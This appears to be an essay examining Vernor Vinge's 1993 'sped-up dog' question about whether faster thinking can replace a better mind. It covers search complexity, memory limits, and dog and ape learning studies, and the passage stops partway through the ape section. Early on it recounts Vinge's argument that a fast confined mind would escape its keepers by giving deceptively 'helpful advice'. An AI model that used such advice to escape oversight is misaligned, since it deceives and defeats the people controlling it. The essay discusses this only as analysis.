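# Vernor Vinge's sped-up dog: can thinking faster make up for a lesser mind?

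## What Vinge wrote about the dog, and the argument it contains

The sped-up dog is a thought experiment about the difference between a faster mind and a better one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist at San Diego State University and well-known science fiction writer, presented it in 1993. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of such a life would ever produce a human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no. If he was right, more thinking time cannot make up for some differences between minds, and a machine that thinks as people do, only faster, may be a poor model for a machine that thinks better than people do.

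Nobody can run a living brain at a thousand times its natural pace, but a computer program runs faster on faster hardware. So if a mind could exist as a program, its owner could speed it up without knowing how it works, whether engineers wrote it from scratch or copied it from a brain (an "upload"). Improving a mind in some other way looks much harder, since someone would have to know what to change. Vinge asks how much speed alone can achieve.

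### The paper and the parenthesis

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted speculative, far-term ideas, according to the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through computers that "wake up", large networks and their users, very close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event the Singularity because he thought that existing models of the future would fail once minds greater than ours drove progress, including the creation of still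 greater minds.

The dog turns up on the fifth of the paper's twelve pages, in a parenthesis, while Vinge is arguing about something else. Eric Drexler, the author of *Engines of Creation* (1986), had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement hopeless. Imagine, he wrote, that you are shut in your house with only a thin data link to your masters, and that they think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. (One of your years would take the masters about half a minute.)

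Vinge then opens a parenthesis and uses the term *weak superhumanity* for the prisoner's kind of mind, which is human-equivalent but thinks faster. *Strong superhumanity* would be "more than cranking up the clock speed" on such a mind. He concedes that it is hard to say precisely what the "more" would be, though the difference "appears to be profound". He illustrates it with a sped-up dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He adds, in a nested parenthesis, that a dog mind might show us something different if it were "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed. Finally, he objects that most other people's speculation seems to be based on weak superhumanity, when he thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

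Vinge asked a question and left it unanswered. He offered no evidence about dogs and didn't say what an insight is, so the passage relies on an intuition that he expected readers to share. Because he asked about "any" insight, answering no means claiming that the dog would never arrive at even one thing of the kind that people understand and dogs do not. This is a stronger claim than the obvious one that a fast dog would not become the equal of a person in general.

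Vinge's remark about rewiring implies that the dog's shortcoming is the way its mind is organised, since he has already given it fast hardware and a thousand years. He evidently thought speed would be worth having once the organisation was right, because he speeds up the rewired dog too, but he does not say whether rewiring alone would be enough. He had already written about an animal with an improved mind in his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence. Elsewhere in the 1993 paper, he also allowed for the opposite of the sped-up dog, a human-equivalent mind on underpowered hardware that would be "literally slow".

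Vinge says a little more about strong superhumanity near the end of the paper. He expected such minds to communicate at rates far above speech or writing, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. None of these abilities is a matter of clock speed. But he never gave a test for telling weak from strong superhumanity, and the boundary is vague. A human-equivalent mind with ten times the working memory has more than extra speed, so it no longer strictly fits the definition of weak superhumanity, yet few people would call the difference profound. The distinction is clear only when nothing but the mind's speed has changed.

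### A common misquotation, and a missing remark

Vinge wrote that the dog's mind runs at "very high speed", without saying how much faster that is. People who retell the story often say the dog thinks "a thousand times faster", but the thousand in Vinge's version is a number of years.

The slip has two likely sources. One is the symposium text itself, where the paragraph after the dog imagines a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities. The other is a 1998 draft *FAQ* on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 renamed the two categories speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. Bostrom applied the factor of a thousand to a human upload, which would see the world around it slow down by the same factor. He then turned to the dog and, where Vinge had asked a question, stated that speeding up a dog's brain would not be enough. A reader who merges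 the two sentences gets a dog running at a thousand times normal speed and a settled answer, neither of which is in Vinge's text. Another early reader, the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, kept closer to the original distinction. His *(Ir)Relevance of Transhumanity in a Strong AI Future* (1998) described the weak kind of machine as one that might get through a month of thinking in a few minutes and still be no better at thinking than a human.

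Vinge later revised the passage himself. Stewart Brand had asked him to write about the Singularity for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, and Brand recalls in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Vinge sent a revised version of the NASA paper. The dog question is word for word the same, but the brackets are gone, so it is now part of the main argument, and "most speculations" has become "many". The remark about rewiring is also gone. Vinge cut a good deal else from the magazine version, including the willing slave, so he may simply have wanted a shorter piece, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind. But without the remark, magazine readers see only a contrast between a fast mind and a different mind. They miss the hint that a dog's mind could close the gap if it were first reorganised and then sped up.

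The remark is also missing from Vinge's annotated reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), which keeps the magazine's wording for the dog and does not comment on it. But one of the new notes, which he wrote in 2003, returns to the idea behind the remark. Vinge had come to believe that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might build computers with ample raw power but never manage to organise the parts to produce superhuman behaviour. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, including its speed. Under this law, each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount to that maximum. He meant the law to describe large software projects and did not apply it to dogs, but it comes from the same suspicion that power without the right structure achieves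 less than one would hope.

### How long is a thousand years?

Two quantities need keeping apart. The *speed-up factor* is the number of times faster than its biological original a mind runs. *Subjective time* is time as the mind itself would count it, and the relation between them is a multiplication:

subjective time = speed-up factor × outside time

A mind sped up by a factor of 1,000 lives a thousand years in one calendar year. At a factor of 1,000,000, the speed ratio between Vinge's prisoner and the masters, the same thousand years take less than nine hours. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", his talk at the same symposium, included in NASA's proceedings, Moravec imagined hardware that would give a mind a year of thinking in one second, a factor of about 31.6 million.

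| Speed-up factor | Outside time needed for 1,000 subjective years | Subjective time in one outside day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 1 day |
| 100 | 10 years | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | about 2,700 years |
| 31.6 million (Moravec's second) | 16 minutes 40 seconds | about 86,400 years |

The table also shows why the misquotation does some harm. We can't tell how much thinking a mind has done from a speed-up factor alone. A dog that runs at a thousand times normal speed for one afternoon has lived through only a few months. Vinge specified the thousand years because that is the quantity that matters to his question, and he left the factor vague because almost any large number would serve. In principle, he didn't need the speed-up at all, since a dog that somehow lived for a thousand years at the ordinary pace would have had the same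 amount of thinking. The high speed allows an experimenter to live to see the result.

The same arithmetic suggests what Vinge meant when he wrote that a weakly superhuman mind would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a speedup of a million, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years. He doesn't say in that passage why the mind would burn out, but later in the paper he says that a mind whose capacity never grows would eventually repeat itself.

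### The argument in four steps

Vinge's question becomes an argument once one fills in the answer he expected and the use he made of it:

1. Speeding a mind up adds thoughts but does not change the thinker.
2. No amount of dog thinking yields a human insight.
3. Some possible minds stand to humans as humans stand to dogs.
4. Therefore no speed-up of a human mind would equal those minds.

The *direct reach* of a mind *m*, written *R*(*m*), is everything it could come to understand by its own thinking, given as much subjective time as it liked. Let *R*(*m*, *t*) be the part of *R*(*m*) that *m* has understood after a subjective time *t*. This part may grow as *t* grows, but it always stays within *R*(*m*). A mind sped up by a factor *k* for an outside time *T* has *kT* of subjective time, so it has understood *R*(*m*, *kT*). Raising *k* lets the mind cover its direct reach sooner but does not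 enlarge that reach.

That is exactly what it means to say that speed adds thoughts without changing the thinker, and in this form the claim is close to true by definition. It depends on keeping the mind's organisation fixed, as Vinge did when he treated the rewired dog as a separate case. It also assumes that the faster mind has as much to look at and work on per subjective year as the slower one would have had.

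The claim that every human insight lies outside *R*(dog) is different, because it is a factual claim about an animal and could turn out false. Perhaps a dog that lived a thousand years in good health would reach an insight we would have to call human. Most people feel sure that it would not, but in this passage Vinge offers no support beyond that intuition.

The argument depends most on its next step, the analogy, which also has the least support. The analogy supposes that there could be a mind, *s*, with insights that lie outside *R*(human) as ours lie outside *R*(dog). If there could, no values of *k* and *T*, however large, will put those insights into *R*(human, *kT*). But the dog shows at most that such a gap can exist between two minds. It gives no direct evidence that one could exist between us and a higher mind. Someone might hold that humans crossed a threshold that dogs have not,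 and that past it thinkers are limited only by time and patience. Vinge did not argue against that view in the paper. He offered further comparisons with animals, such as his remark that a truly superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. These comparisons help a reader picture the relation, but they presuppose that it can also hold between a higher mind and us.

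The conclusion also covers only what a mind can come to understand by itself. The four steps do not rule out that a human-equivalent mind with a great deal of subjective time might try to build a better mind, or work out how to rewire its own. A dog can do neither, so in Vinge's aside somebody else has to do the rewiring.

Participants at the symposium had a similar argument during a panel discussion, which NASA published as a transcript. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked why anyone should think that learning programs would become smarter than us and not merely faster. Moravec replied that if they were like us and faster, they were smarter, because they could take on problems that we cannot. He said that people can handle almost arbitrarily big problems with enough paper and sharp pencils, but they have limited time, and a faster thinker can fit a bigger problem into the same time. Krueger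 agreed, pointing out that we already describe intelligence in terms of speed when we call someone a quick study, or slow. Landis objected that Einstein's discovery of relativity would still have been an impressive achievement if it had taken fifty years. An audience member agreed with Landis, noting that the first adding machine was already faster than a human at one task. This speaker suggested that we might be no better placed to conceive of an intelligence greater than ours than a rose bush is to understand the deer that is eating it.

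Vinge sat on the same panel but did not join this exchange, though the disagreement is central to his question. Moravec's answer is better read as doubting the analogy than as denying that speed leaves the thinker unchanged. If paper, pencils and time are enough to solve almost any problem, then human limits are mostly limits of time, speed removes them, and little is left for a strongly superhuman mind to be better at. The dog is no counterexample, since a dog cannot do anything with a pencil. Moravec asserted that every insight can be reached with enough paper but did not show it, much as Vinge relied on the opposite intuition. Landis's point about Einstein is sound, but it establishes only that we admire depth as well as quickness, which is less than he wanted. It does not settle whether a lesser mind with unlimited time would eventually have arrived at relativity, which is the question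 in Vinge's dog example.

### Whether speed is worth anything

Vinge thought that even a human-equivalent mind, if it ran a million times faster than its keepers, would defeat their attempts to confine it, so he can hardly have meant the passage to belittle speed. He did not hold the fifth claim that people often add to the other four, that a mind that is only fast has little strategic value because speed cannot turn a human-level mind into a greater one, and that nobody need fear such a mind or go to much trouble to build it.

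The four steps also do not support the claim. They are about which insights a mind could ever have, whereas strategic value depends on what a mind can get done against rivals and within a deadline. Connecting the two requires the extra premise that a mind gains an advantage only from insights its rivals could never reach. Ordinary competition gives little reason to believe that. If two chess players are equally strong but one has an hour for each move and the other has ten seconds, the player with more time has an advantage, even without finding any idea that was beyond the other's ability.

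Keeping the two claims apart also helps reconcile the dog with a sentence in the opening pages of the 1993 paper. Vinge writes there that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. This is consistent with the dog, because humans' speed comes from an ability to simulate the world internally, and running a dog's mind faster would not obviously supply that ability. But he goes on to say that machines which execute such simulations "at much higher speeds" will bring a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Here speed alone seems to produce a jump as large as the one he denies to the dog. The two statements are compatible if the one about machines concerns the pace of events and the one about the dog concerns the depth of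 a mind. If the important decisions took seconds, the world would be radically different for humans, even if no one in it ever had a thought that a human could not have had.

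## What extra speed adds to a mind that stays the same

If speed adds thoughts without changing the thinker, the value of those thoughts depends on how much they add to earlier ones. Over a thousand years, a mind could repeat the same thoughts, make slow progress, or have a small chance each year of finding something new. Elementary results about memory, search and probability give rough numbers for these possibilities.

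### A fixed memory has to repeat in the end

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a wheel with three positions that clicks round to the next one every second. If nobody touches it, it repeats the same sequence for ever. Every machine with a finite memory also ends up repeating itself, provided that it takes in nothing from outside and its present state fully determines its next one. A memory of S bits, each of them 0 or 1, has 2^S possible states, so a ten-bit memory has 1,024. After 2^S steps the machine has passed through 2^S + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must have come up twice. Whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, so the machine goes round in a cycle from then on. "Memory" here means all the hardware that can take on different states, not just memories of the past, as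 the programmer Hal Finney stressed in a 2002 mailing-list post.

Speed only makes the repetition start sooner. A 40-bit machine has about 1.1 trillion states, so at a million steps a second it can run for at most 12.7 days before it repeats itself. If it runs a thousand times faster, it goes through the same steps in the same order and starts repeating within 18 minutes. This limits the direct reach of a mind sealed off from the world. Once such a mind starts repeating itself, extra subjective time adds nothing to *R*(*m*, *t*), because it only has thoughts it has had before.

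Near the end of his paper, Vinge made a remark about immortality that sounds like this theorem. He wrote that a mind of constant capacity could not live for ever. Within a few millennia, he thought, it would resemble a "repeating tape loop" more than a human being. To live for ever, it would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the mind it had originally been. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described the same choice in *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015). Given infinite time, he argued, you either repeat your experiences without remembering them or move on to experiences so alien that it is doubtful whether the being who has them is still you.

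The theorem requires surprisingly little growth. In *Time without end*, which Vinge cites, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory" and looked for a memory that could expand without using more matter. He proposed using quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, an observer could measure the angle to more and more digits, and the memory's capacity would grow with the logarithm of time. In a 1998 mailing-list post about Dyson's paper, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg worked out that logarithmic growth is also the slowest that avoids a loop. A system with N bits can take at most 2^N steps before it needs another bit. That bit doubles the number of states, so the system can run for about twice as long in total before it needs the next one.

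The same calculation shows that the theorem has little bearing on a period of only a thousand years, or about 3.16 × 10^10 seconds. If a mind takes a billion billion steps per second, surely more than any account of thinking requires, it takes about 3.16 × 10^28 steps in that time. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 94.7, so 95 bits, about the memory taken up by twelve characters of plain text, are enough to get through the whole period without a forced repetition. Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Even at the lowest estimate, the number of possible states has about three billion digits, while the number of steps has 29. If we allow a dog only a thousandth of that capacity, the number of states still has about three million digits. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the general point that even a system of a few hundred elements would need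 longer than the age of the universe to run through its possible states, as Balwit relates for students in *Computation Series*.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post raised a similar objection, that a mind wouldn't be forced to repeat itself until many times the age of the universe had passed. Schwitzgebel can reply that he was writing about infinite time, but that reply doesn't help Vinge, who spoke of a few thousand years. Vinge's remark makes more sense as a guess about psychology, that a mind would run out of interesting variations long before it ran out of states. That may well be right. Many people settle into routines within decades, though presumably their brains never return to exactly the same state. But the theorem doesn't support the guess, and Vinge's figures were loose. He allowed a few weeks before burnout, which at a million-fold speed is tens of thousands of subjective years,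 not a few thousand.

Avoiding repetition doesn't require insight either. A 95-bit counter that adds one at every step can run for the thousand years without showing the same number twice.

The proof also fails for a mind that can look around. Turing's wheel has a lever that stops it, and once somebody uses the lever, the sequence of positions need never settle into a cycle. A dog that can see and smell is in the same situation, as long as the world supplies news quickly enough for a sped-up dog, which is a separate difficulty. A random element in the machine would also break the cycle. But neither outside input nor randomness enlarges the memory. The wheel has three states, so it cannot keep count of how often somebody has pulled the lever. Similarly, a mind with S bits can tell apart at most 2^S different pasts, and over a long life it must overwrite old material with new unless it can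 write things down.

### How much further a faster search gets

A thousand-year life would not come near the limit set by memory, but a mind that has to search for its answers reaches a limit much sooner. Suppose that a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, that only one combination of answers solves it, and that the mind knows no better method than trying them all. This assumption about the method keeps the arithmetic simple; a cleverer method might solve the same problem far faster. There are 2^n combinations. At a million combinations a second, the mind can try every combination of 31 choices in an hour. A mind a thousand times faster can try a thousand times as many combinations in that hour, which is enough for 41 choices.

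If each added choice doubles the time a problem takes, a mind sped up k times can handle n′ choices in the time it used to need for n, where 2^n′ = k × 2^n. Taking logarithms gives n′ = n + log₂ k, so a thousandfold speed-up adds 9.97 choices. With b options at each step instead of two, the gain is log_b k. If the time grows only with the square of the problem's size, the size can grow by a factor of √k. Michael Garey and David Johnson tabulated several such cases in their 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*, and UBC's course page *Understanding Time Complexity* reprints their figures. The table below extends them to a million-fold speed-up and adds a case with 30 options per step.

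| How the cost grows with size n | Largest problem at 1,000 times the speed | Largest problem at 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| With n² | 31.6 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| With n³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |
| Doubles with each step | 9.97 more steps | 19.93 more steps |
| Triples with each step | 6.29 more steps | 12.58 more steps |
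| Multiplies by 30 with each step | 2.03 more steps | 4.06 more steps |

The value of speed depends heavily on the task. In reading, checking or copying, where twice as much material takes twice as long, a thousandfold speed-up lets a mind get through a thousand times as much in the same time. In blind search, it adds only a few steps, and it adds the same number whether the mind could previously manage 13 steps or 1,000.

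Even the thousandfold column overstates the gain for Vinge's dog. If an ordinary dog lives for ten years, a thousand years gives it a hundred times the usual thinking time. In a search that doubles in size with each choice, that is enough for 6.64 more choices. With 30 options at each step, it is enough for about one and a third more steps.

Claude Shannon (1950) did these sums for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly a thousand. Shannon considered a machine that examines every line of play to a depth of three moves for each side. That is about a billion positions, and at one position per microsecond the machine needs more than 16 minutes to choose a move. A machine a thousand times faster could choose the same move in about a second, or spend the 16 minutes looking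 four moves ahead instead of three. To play perfectly from the opening, it would have to work through something like 10^120 lines of play, which would take it as long as 10^117 lines would take the original machine.

Shannon compared the machine with a chess master in an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had masters analyse positions aloud. This master considered 44 positions before choosing a move, and the longest line ran to nine single moves. An exhaustive search to that depth would cover about 20 trillion positions, some 450 billion times as many. This is one master and one position, and the master might have missed something that the exhaustive search would have found. Still, none of the speed-ups that Vinge or Moravec mentioned is large enough to make up that difference. Shannon concluded that "a little selection goes a long way", and selection, unlike speed, depends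 on how the player's thinking is organised.

Computer science students learn the same lesson about algorithms. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a textbook chapter, compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. For 1,024 items, the first takes 1,048,576 steps and the second 10,240, about 100 times fewer. For a million items, the difference is a factor of about 50,000. A faster machine speeds up a method by the same factor whatever the size of the problem, while the advantage of the better method grows with size. The chapter adds that the better method also gains more from a faster machine, and Vinge's rewired dog is likewise reorganised first and then sped up.

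Turing noted in 1950 that some machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought it was probably unnecessary to make them any faster, and saw the problem as how to programme them.

A few extra steps can still matter. Seeing one move further ahead can decide a chess game, and an insight may lie just past the point where a slower search stopped. But a mind that searches blindly will find the insight only if it is that close, because even a thousand years of thinking lets it search only a little further.

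### Rare insights and impossible ones

People reach some insights by luck rather than by working through a list of combinations, and more time gives them more chances to get lucky. Let p be the chance that a mind has a particular insight in any one subjective year, and assume for simplicity that p is constant and the years are independent. The chance of missing the insight T years in a row is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of having it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

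| Chance per subjective year (p) | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance within 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows p for any insight in any animal, but they show what must be true for the dog argument to work. If a dog had one chance in a thousand per year of reaching some human insight, it would probably get there within Vinge's thousand years. It would almost certainly fail in that time only if p were far below one in a thousand. For speed to count for nothing, no amount of dog thinking could ever be enough, which means p must be zero. At a speed-up factor of a million, a mind lives through the million years of the last column in one calendar year, so an insight with a one-in-a-million chance per subjective year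 would probably come within that year.

Vinge made the assumption harder to satisfy by asking about "any" human insight. Suppose there are 10,000 human insights and a dog has a one-in-a-million chance per year of reaching each one, independently of the others. The dog then has about a 1% chance per year of reaching at least one, and is almost certain to reach one within a thousand years.

In practice p can be negligible without being zero. Shannon considered a chess player who picks every move at random from the legal ones, and put its chance of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about 10^−75. Playing a million random games a second for a thousand years would raise the chance of at least one win to about 3 × 10^−59. Even if the random player won, it would have understood nothing and would play the next game just as badly. For a dog to gain an insight from doing something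 clever by chance, it would also need to notice what it had done and remember it. If dogs cannot do that for a certain kind of idea, then p is zero for ideas of that kind, however often a dog happens to do the right thing.

To illustrate how a mind might fall short in this way, Turing compared an idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile. Below a critical size, the disturbance dies away, but above it each neutron sets off more than one other and the reaction grows. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a few are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical". He admitted that this was not a convincing argument, and he gave no numbers.

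Suppose that each idea leads to one further idea half the time and otherwise to nothing. A chain of 20 further ideas then follows about once in a million attempts, and a chain of 60 about once in a billion billion. A mind that starts a thousand chains a day starts about 365 million in a thousand years. In that time it should complete a chain of 20 some 350 times, a chain of about 28 once, and a chain of 60 practically never. Another thousandfold increase in thinking time adds only ten links to the 28, for the same reason that it added ten yes-or-no choices to the search. So a subcritical mind with a great deal of time will have some long trains of thought, but their length grows only with the logarithm of its time.

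These calculations all hold p or its equivalent fixed, but learning can change it. Suppose that p starts at one in a million and doubles every century because the mind builds on what it has already worked out. The chance of success within a thousand years is then about 14%, compared with 0.1% if p stays fixed, and nearly all of the increase comes in the last few centuries. If p instead starts at one in a thousand but halves every century, because the mind has used up its fresh ideas and goes back to old ones, the chance over a thousand years is about 13%, compared with 63% if p stays fixed. Living longer would add almost nothing to that 13%. This gradual loss of fresh ideas seems closer to what Vinge feared in the tape loop than an exact repetition of states does.

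The claim that speed leaves the thinker unchanged still holds for a mind that learns. Such a mind changes, but a slower copy with the same experiences would change in the same way after the same subjective time. Any ability to raise p by learning was already part of how the mind was organised. Arithmetic cannot show whether dogs have that ability, or for which kinds of idea.

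## Whether a thousand years would leave a dog without human insight

Psychologists have partly studied whether dogs can build on what they learn. Nobody has run a dog's mind on a computer or kept a dog alive for a thousand years, so the closest evidence comes from a few dogs and apes that people taught intensively for months or years. How far this evidence applies to the sped-up dog depends on several conditions that Vinge did not state.

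### What the thought experiment leaves open

A thousand years is about a hundred dog lifetimes, so the dog must somehow stay healthy. Vinge doesn't say whether it stays a puppy, an adult or an old dog, or how much it remembers. If it forgot each year by the end of the next, it would not get much more out of a thousand years than out of two.

Vinge also doesn't say whether the dog's surroundings speed up with it. If they don't, the dog lives in an almost frozen world. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a ball thrown for two seconds would seem to stay in the air for 33 minutes. The phrase "doggy living" suggests a life with smells, walks and other dogs, which would require a simulated world as fast as the dog.

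The passage mentions no teacher either. Vinge asked whether the years would "add up to" an insight, which suggests that the dog has to reach it alone. The animals in the long training studies all had people who set tasks, corrected mistakes and gave rewards, so their training is a generous test of Vinge's premise. An animal that cannot grasp an idea with years of help is unlikely to find it alone, but success with help does not show that the animal could have managed without it.

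Finally, a fair test of the premise needs a human insight that people named beforehand. If we stop counting an idea as a human insight once a dog turns out to have it, the premise can never be false, and we learn nothing about dogs from it. Psychologists who study children have supplied a modest example, the understanding that words refer to things.

### Dogs that learn the names of things

*Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (Kaminski 2004) describes tests of Rico, a pet border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 toys and balls. The researchers laid out ten of these objects at a time in a room where Rico could not see anyone as he chose, and he fetched 37 of 40 correctly. They then put one new object among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a name he had never heard. He brought the new object in seven of ten sessions, apparently by ruling out the things that already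 had names. Four weeks later, he picked out three of six such objects from among other unfamiliar ones.

Two groups of critics doubted that Rico understood words. He might have preferred new objects, and he might have taken "sock" as a command to fetch the sock rather than as its name. Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, tried to answer them with another border collie, Chaser. They trained her for four to five hours a day over three years and taught her the names of 1,022 objects. To pass the test for each name, she had to pick the right object out of eight, eight times in a row. In each of 145 blind tests, with the trainer in another room, she got at least 18 of 20 objects right.

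Pilley and Reid then gave Chaser three commands (to take an object, paw it or nose it) with three toys, in combinations she had never met. She did the right thing to the right toy in all 14 trials. They concluded that she understood that names refer to objects, an ability usually credited to children. If they are right, and if this counts as a human insight, a dog has already reached one in three years at ordinary speed. A sceptic can reply that Chaser had separate habits for action words and toy words, and combined them without any grasp of reference. Pilley and Reid allow that she may have generalised from commands she had practised on other objects. Even so, the result makes Vinge's "any human insight" look rash.

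Pilley and Reid saw no slowing in Chaser's learning even after a thousand names, and they stopped because they could no longer spare the time. But they taught her only one or two names a day, so the steady rate mostly reflects their timetable and doesn't show how fast she could have learned or where her limit was. Other dogs have managed a similar pace. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, gave six dogs with a talent for names 12 new toys to learn in a week. The dogs typically learned the names and still remembered them when tested one and two months later.

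At Chaser's pace, a dog could learn about 340,000 names in a thousand years, but it would forget some of them along the way. *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024) tested five gifted dogs on 12 names two years after they had learned them, and the dogs remembered between three and nine. Chaser's trainers went through every name she knew once a month. If each fetch takes ten seconds and the dog works five hours a day, it can review 54,000 names in a month. Chaser would have reached that number after about 160 years, and from then on review would take up all her training time. Less frequent review would leave time for more names, and a dog with a better memory would need less of it.

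The figure of 54,000 is close to the 60,000 words that Kaminski gives as the average vocabulary of someone leaving high school. A dog that knew that many names would still not be the equal of a school leaver, who can say the words, combine them and use them to talk about things that are not there. Extra time gives the dog a longer list. Chaser went a little beyond a list, because she also learned three words for categories, "toy", "ball" and "Frisbee". Toys were the objects she was allowed to play with, and she could not have identified them by their looks, since similar things that belonged to the family were not toys.

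Most dogs don't get even that far. Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021), in *Word learning dogs provide an animal model for studying exceptional performance*, searched worldwide for two years and found six dogs that knew many toy names. They gave these dogs and 34 ordinary family dogs three months of training on two new names. All six gifted dogs then passed a test of choosing between two toys, but only one of the 34 others did. The remaining 33 never visibly began to learn, so they had no progress to level off. The introduction to *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* mentions an earlier group that learned no object names in four months but did learn commands for actions. These dogs could evidently learn from people and remember spoken words, but they did not learn to link a word to an object.

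So the answer to Vinge's question may depend on which dog's mind someone copies. Three or four months is short compared with a thousand years, and an ordinary dog might eventually learn. But if training has had no measurable effect so far, there is no trend to suggest that it would.

Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, found that two of the gifted dogs learned a new object's name after hearing it four times while playing with their owner. The same dogs did not learn names from a task like Rico's, in which they had to work out by elimination which object a new word meant. This weakens the case that Rico had inferred what the words meant, because a dog can choose the only unfamiliar object without learning its name.

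On the other hand, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, showed that a small group of gifted dogs can learn the names of objects by overhearing people talk to each other, as 18-month-old children do. Such a dog could learn names without a dedicated teacher, as long as it lived among people who talked. Dror stresses, in a release from Vetmeduni, Vienna's university of veterinary medicine, that most dogs do not learn this way. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* points out that pet dogs grow up surrounded by human speech, much as infants do, yet none of them acquires human language.

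### Causes, and the number of neurons

Learning a name means accepting someone else's convention. Insight into how things work seems closer to what Vinge had in mind, and dogs have done less well at it. In one common test, an animal must pull a string to get the food tied to it. *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, a paper about crows, cites a study which concluded that pet dogs solve the task by trial and error. Crows and parrots often succeed within seconds of first seeing the task, although researchers dispute whether that speed reflects insight.

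A long life allows more trials, but trial and error finds only solutions the animal can stumble on. To apply a solution to a new problem, the animal needs some idea of why it worked. Learning from a failure also requires some idea of its cause. Someone who cannot push a door open may be too weak, or the door may be locked, and the sensible next step depends on which it is. *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?* gives this example and treats whether any animal other than humans can reason this way as an open question. If dogs cannot, a thousand years of failed attempts would teach Vinge's dog what doesn't work but very little about why.

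Dogs have far fewer neurons in the cerebral cortex than humans do. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, dissolved brain tissue from eight species of carnivore and counted the cell nuclei. They examined only two dogs, a small mixed-breed with 429 million cortical neurons and a golden retriever with about 625 million, for an average of 528 million. The usual estimate for the human cortex is about 16 billion, or 30 times as many.

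Measured in neurons multiplied by years, a thousand years of activity in a dog's cortex equals about 33 years in a human's, assuming the neurons are equally busy. If insight depended only on the total amount of neural work, Vinge's dog should have about as much of it as a 33-year-old person. Anyone who finds that absurd must think something else matters, such as how the neurons connect or how many can work on a problem at the same time. A small group of neurons may not be able to do what a large group does together, even if it works for longer.

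Neuron counts alone cannot settle whether a thousand years would leave a dog without human insight. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues regard the number of cortical neurons as a major determinant of what a species can do. They predict that dogs have more flexible minds than cats, since dogs have twice as many of these neurons as the one cat they examined. But they say such claims remain largely a matter of opinion until someone compares the animals' abilities directly. A neuron count also doesn't explain why one family dog learned names when 33 others failed.

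### Apes with years of lessons

The years-long attempts to teach language to apes come closest to giving an animal more time to learn. Apes are our closest relatives, so if they stop short of a human ability even with good teaching, dogs are unlikely to do better.

The most thorough record is of a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues had him raised in a home from the age of two weeks by people who signed to him and to each other (*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, 1979). Over the last 19 months of the project, his vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125, but the average length of what he signed stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. The deaf and hearing children the researchers compared him with started at about the same length, and all of them went on to longer utterances.

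Nim could string more signs together, but the extra signs added little. His longest utterance had 16 signs and amounted to asking for an orange over and over. Video recordings also showed that he often copied his teachers. Of the utterances that came directly after a teacher's, 39 per cent only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. Among children at a similar stage, such repetitions made up 18 per cent of utterances.

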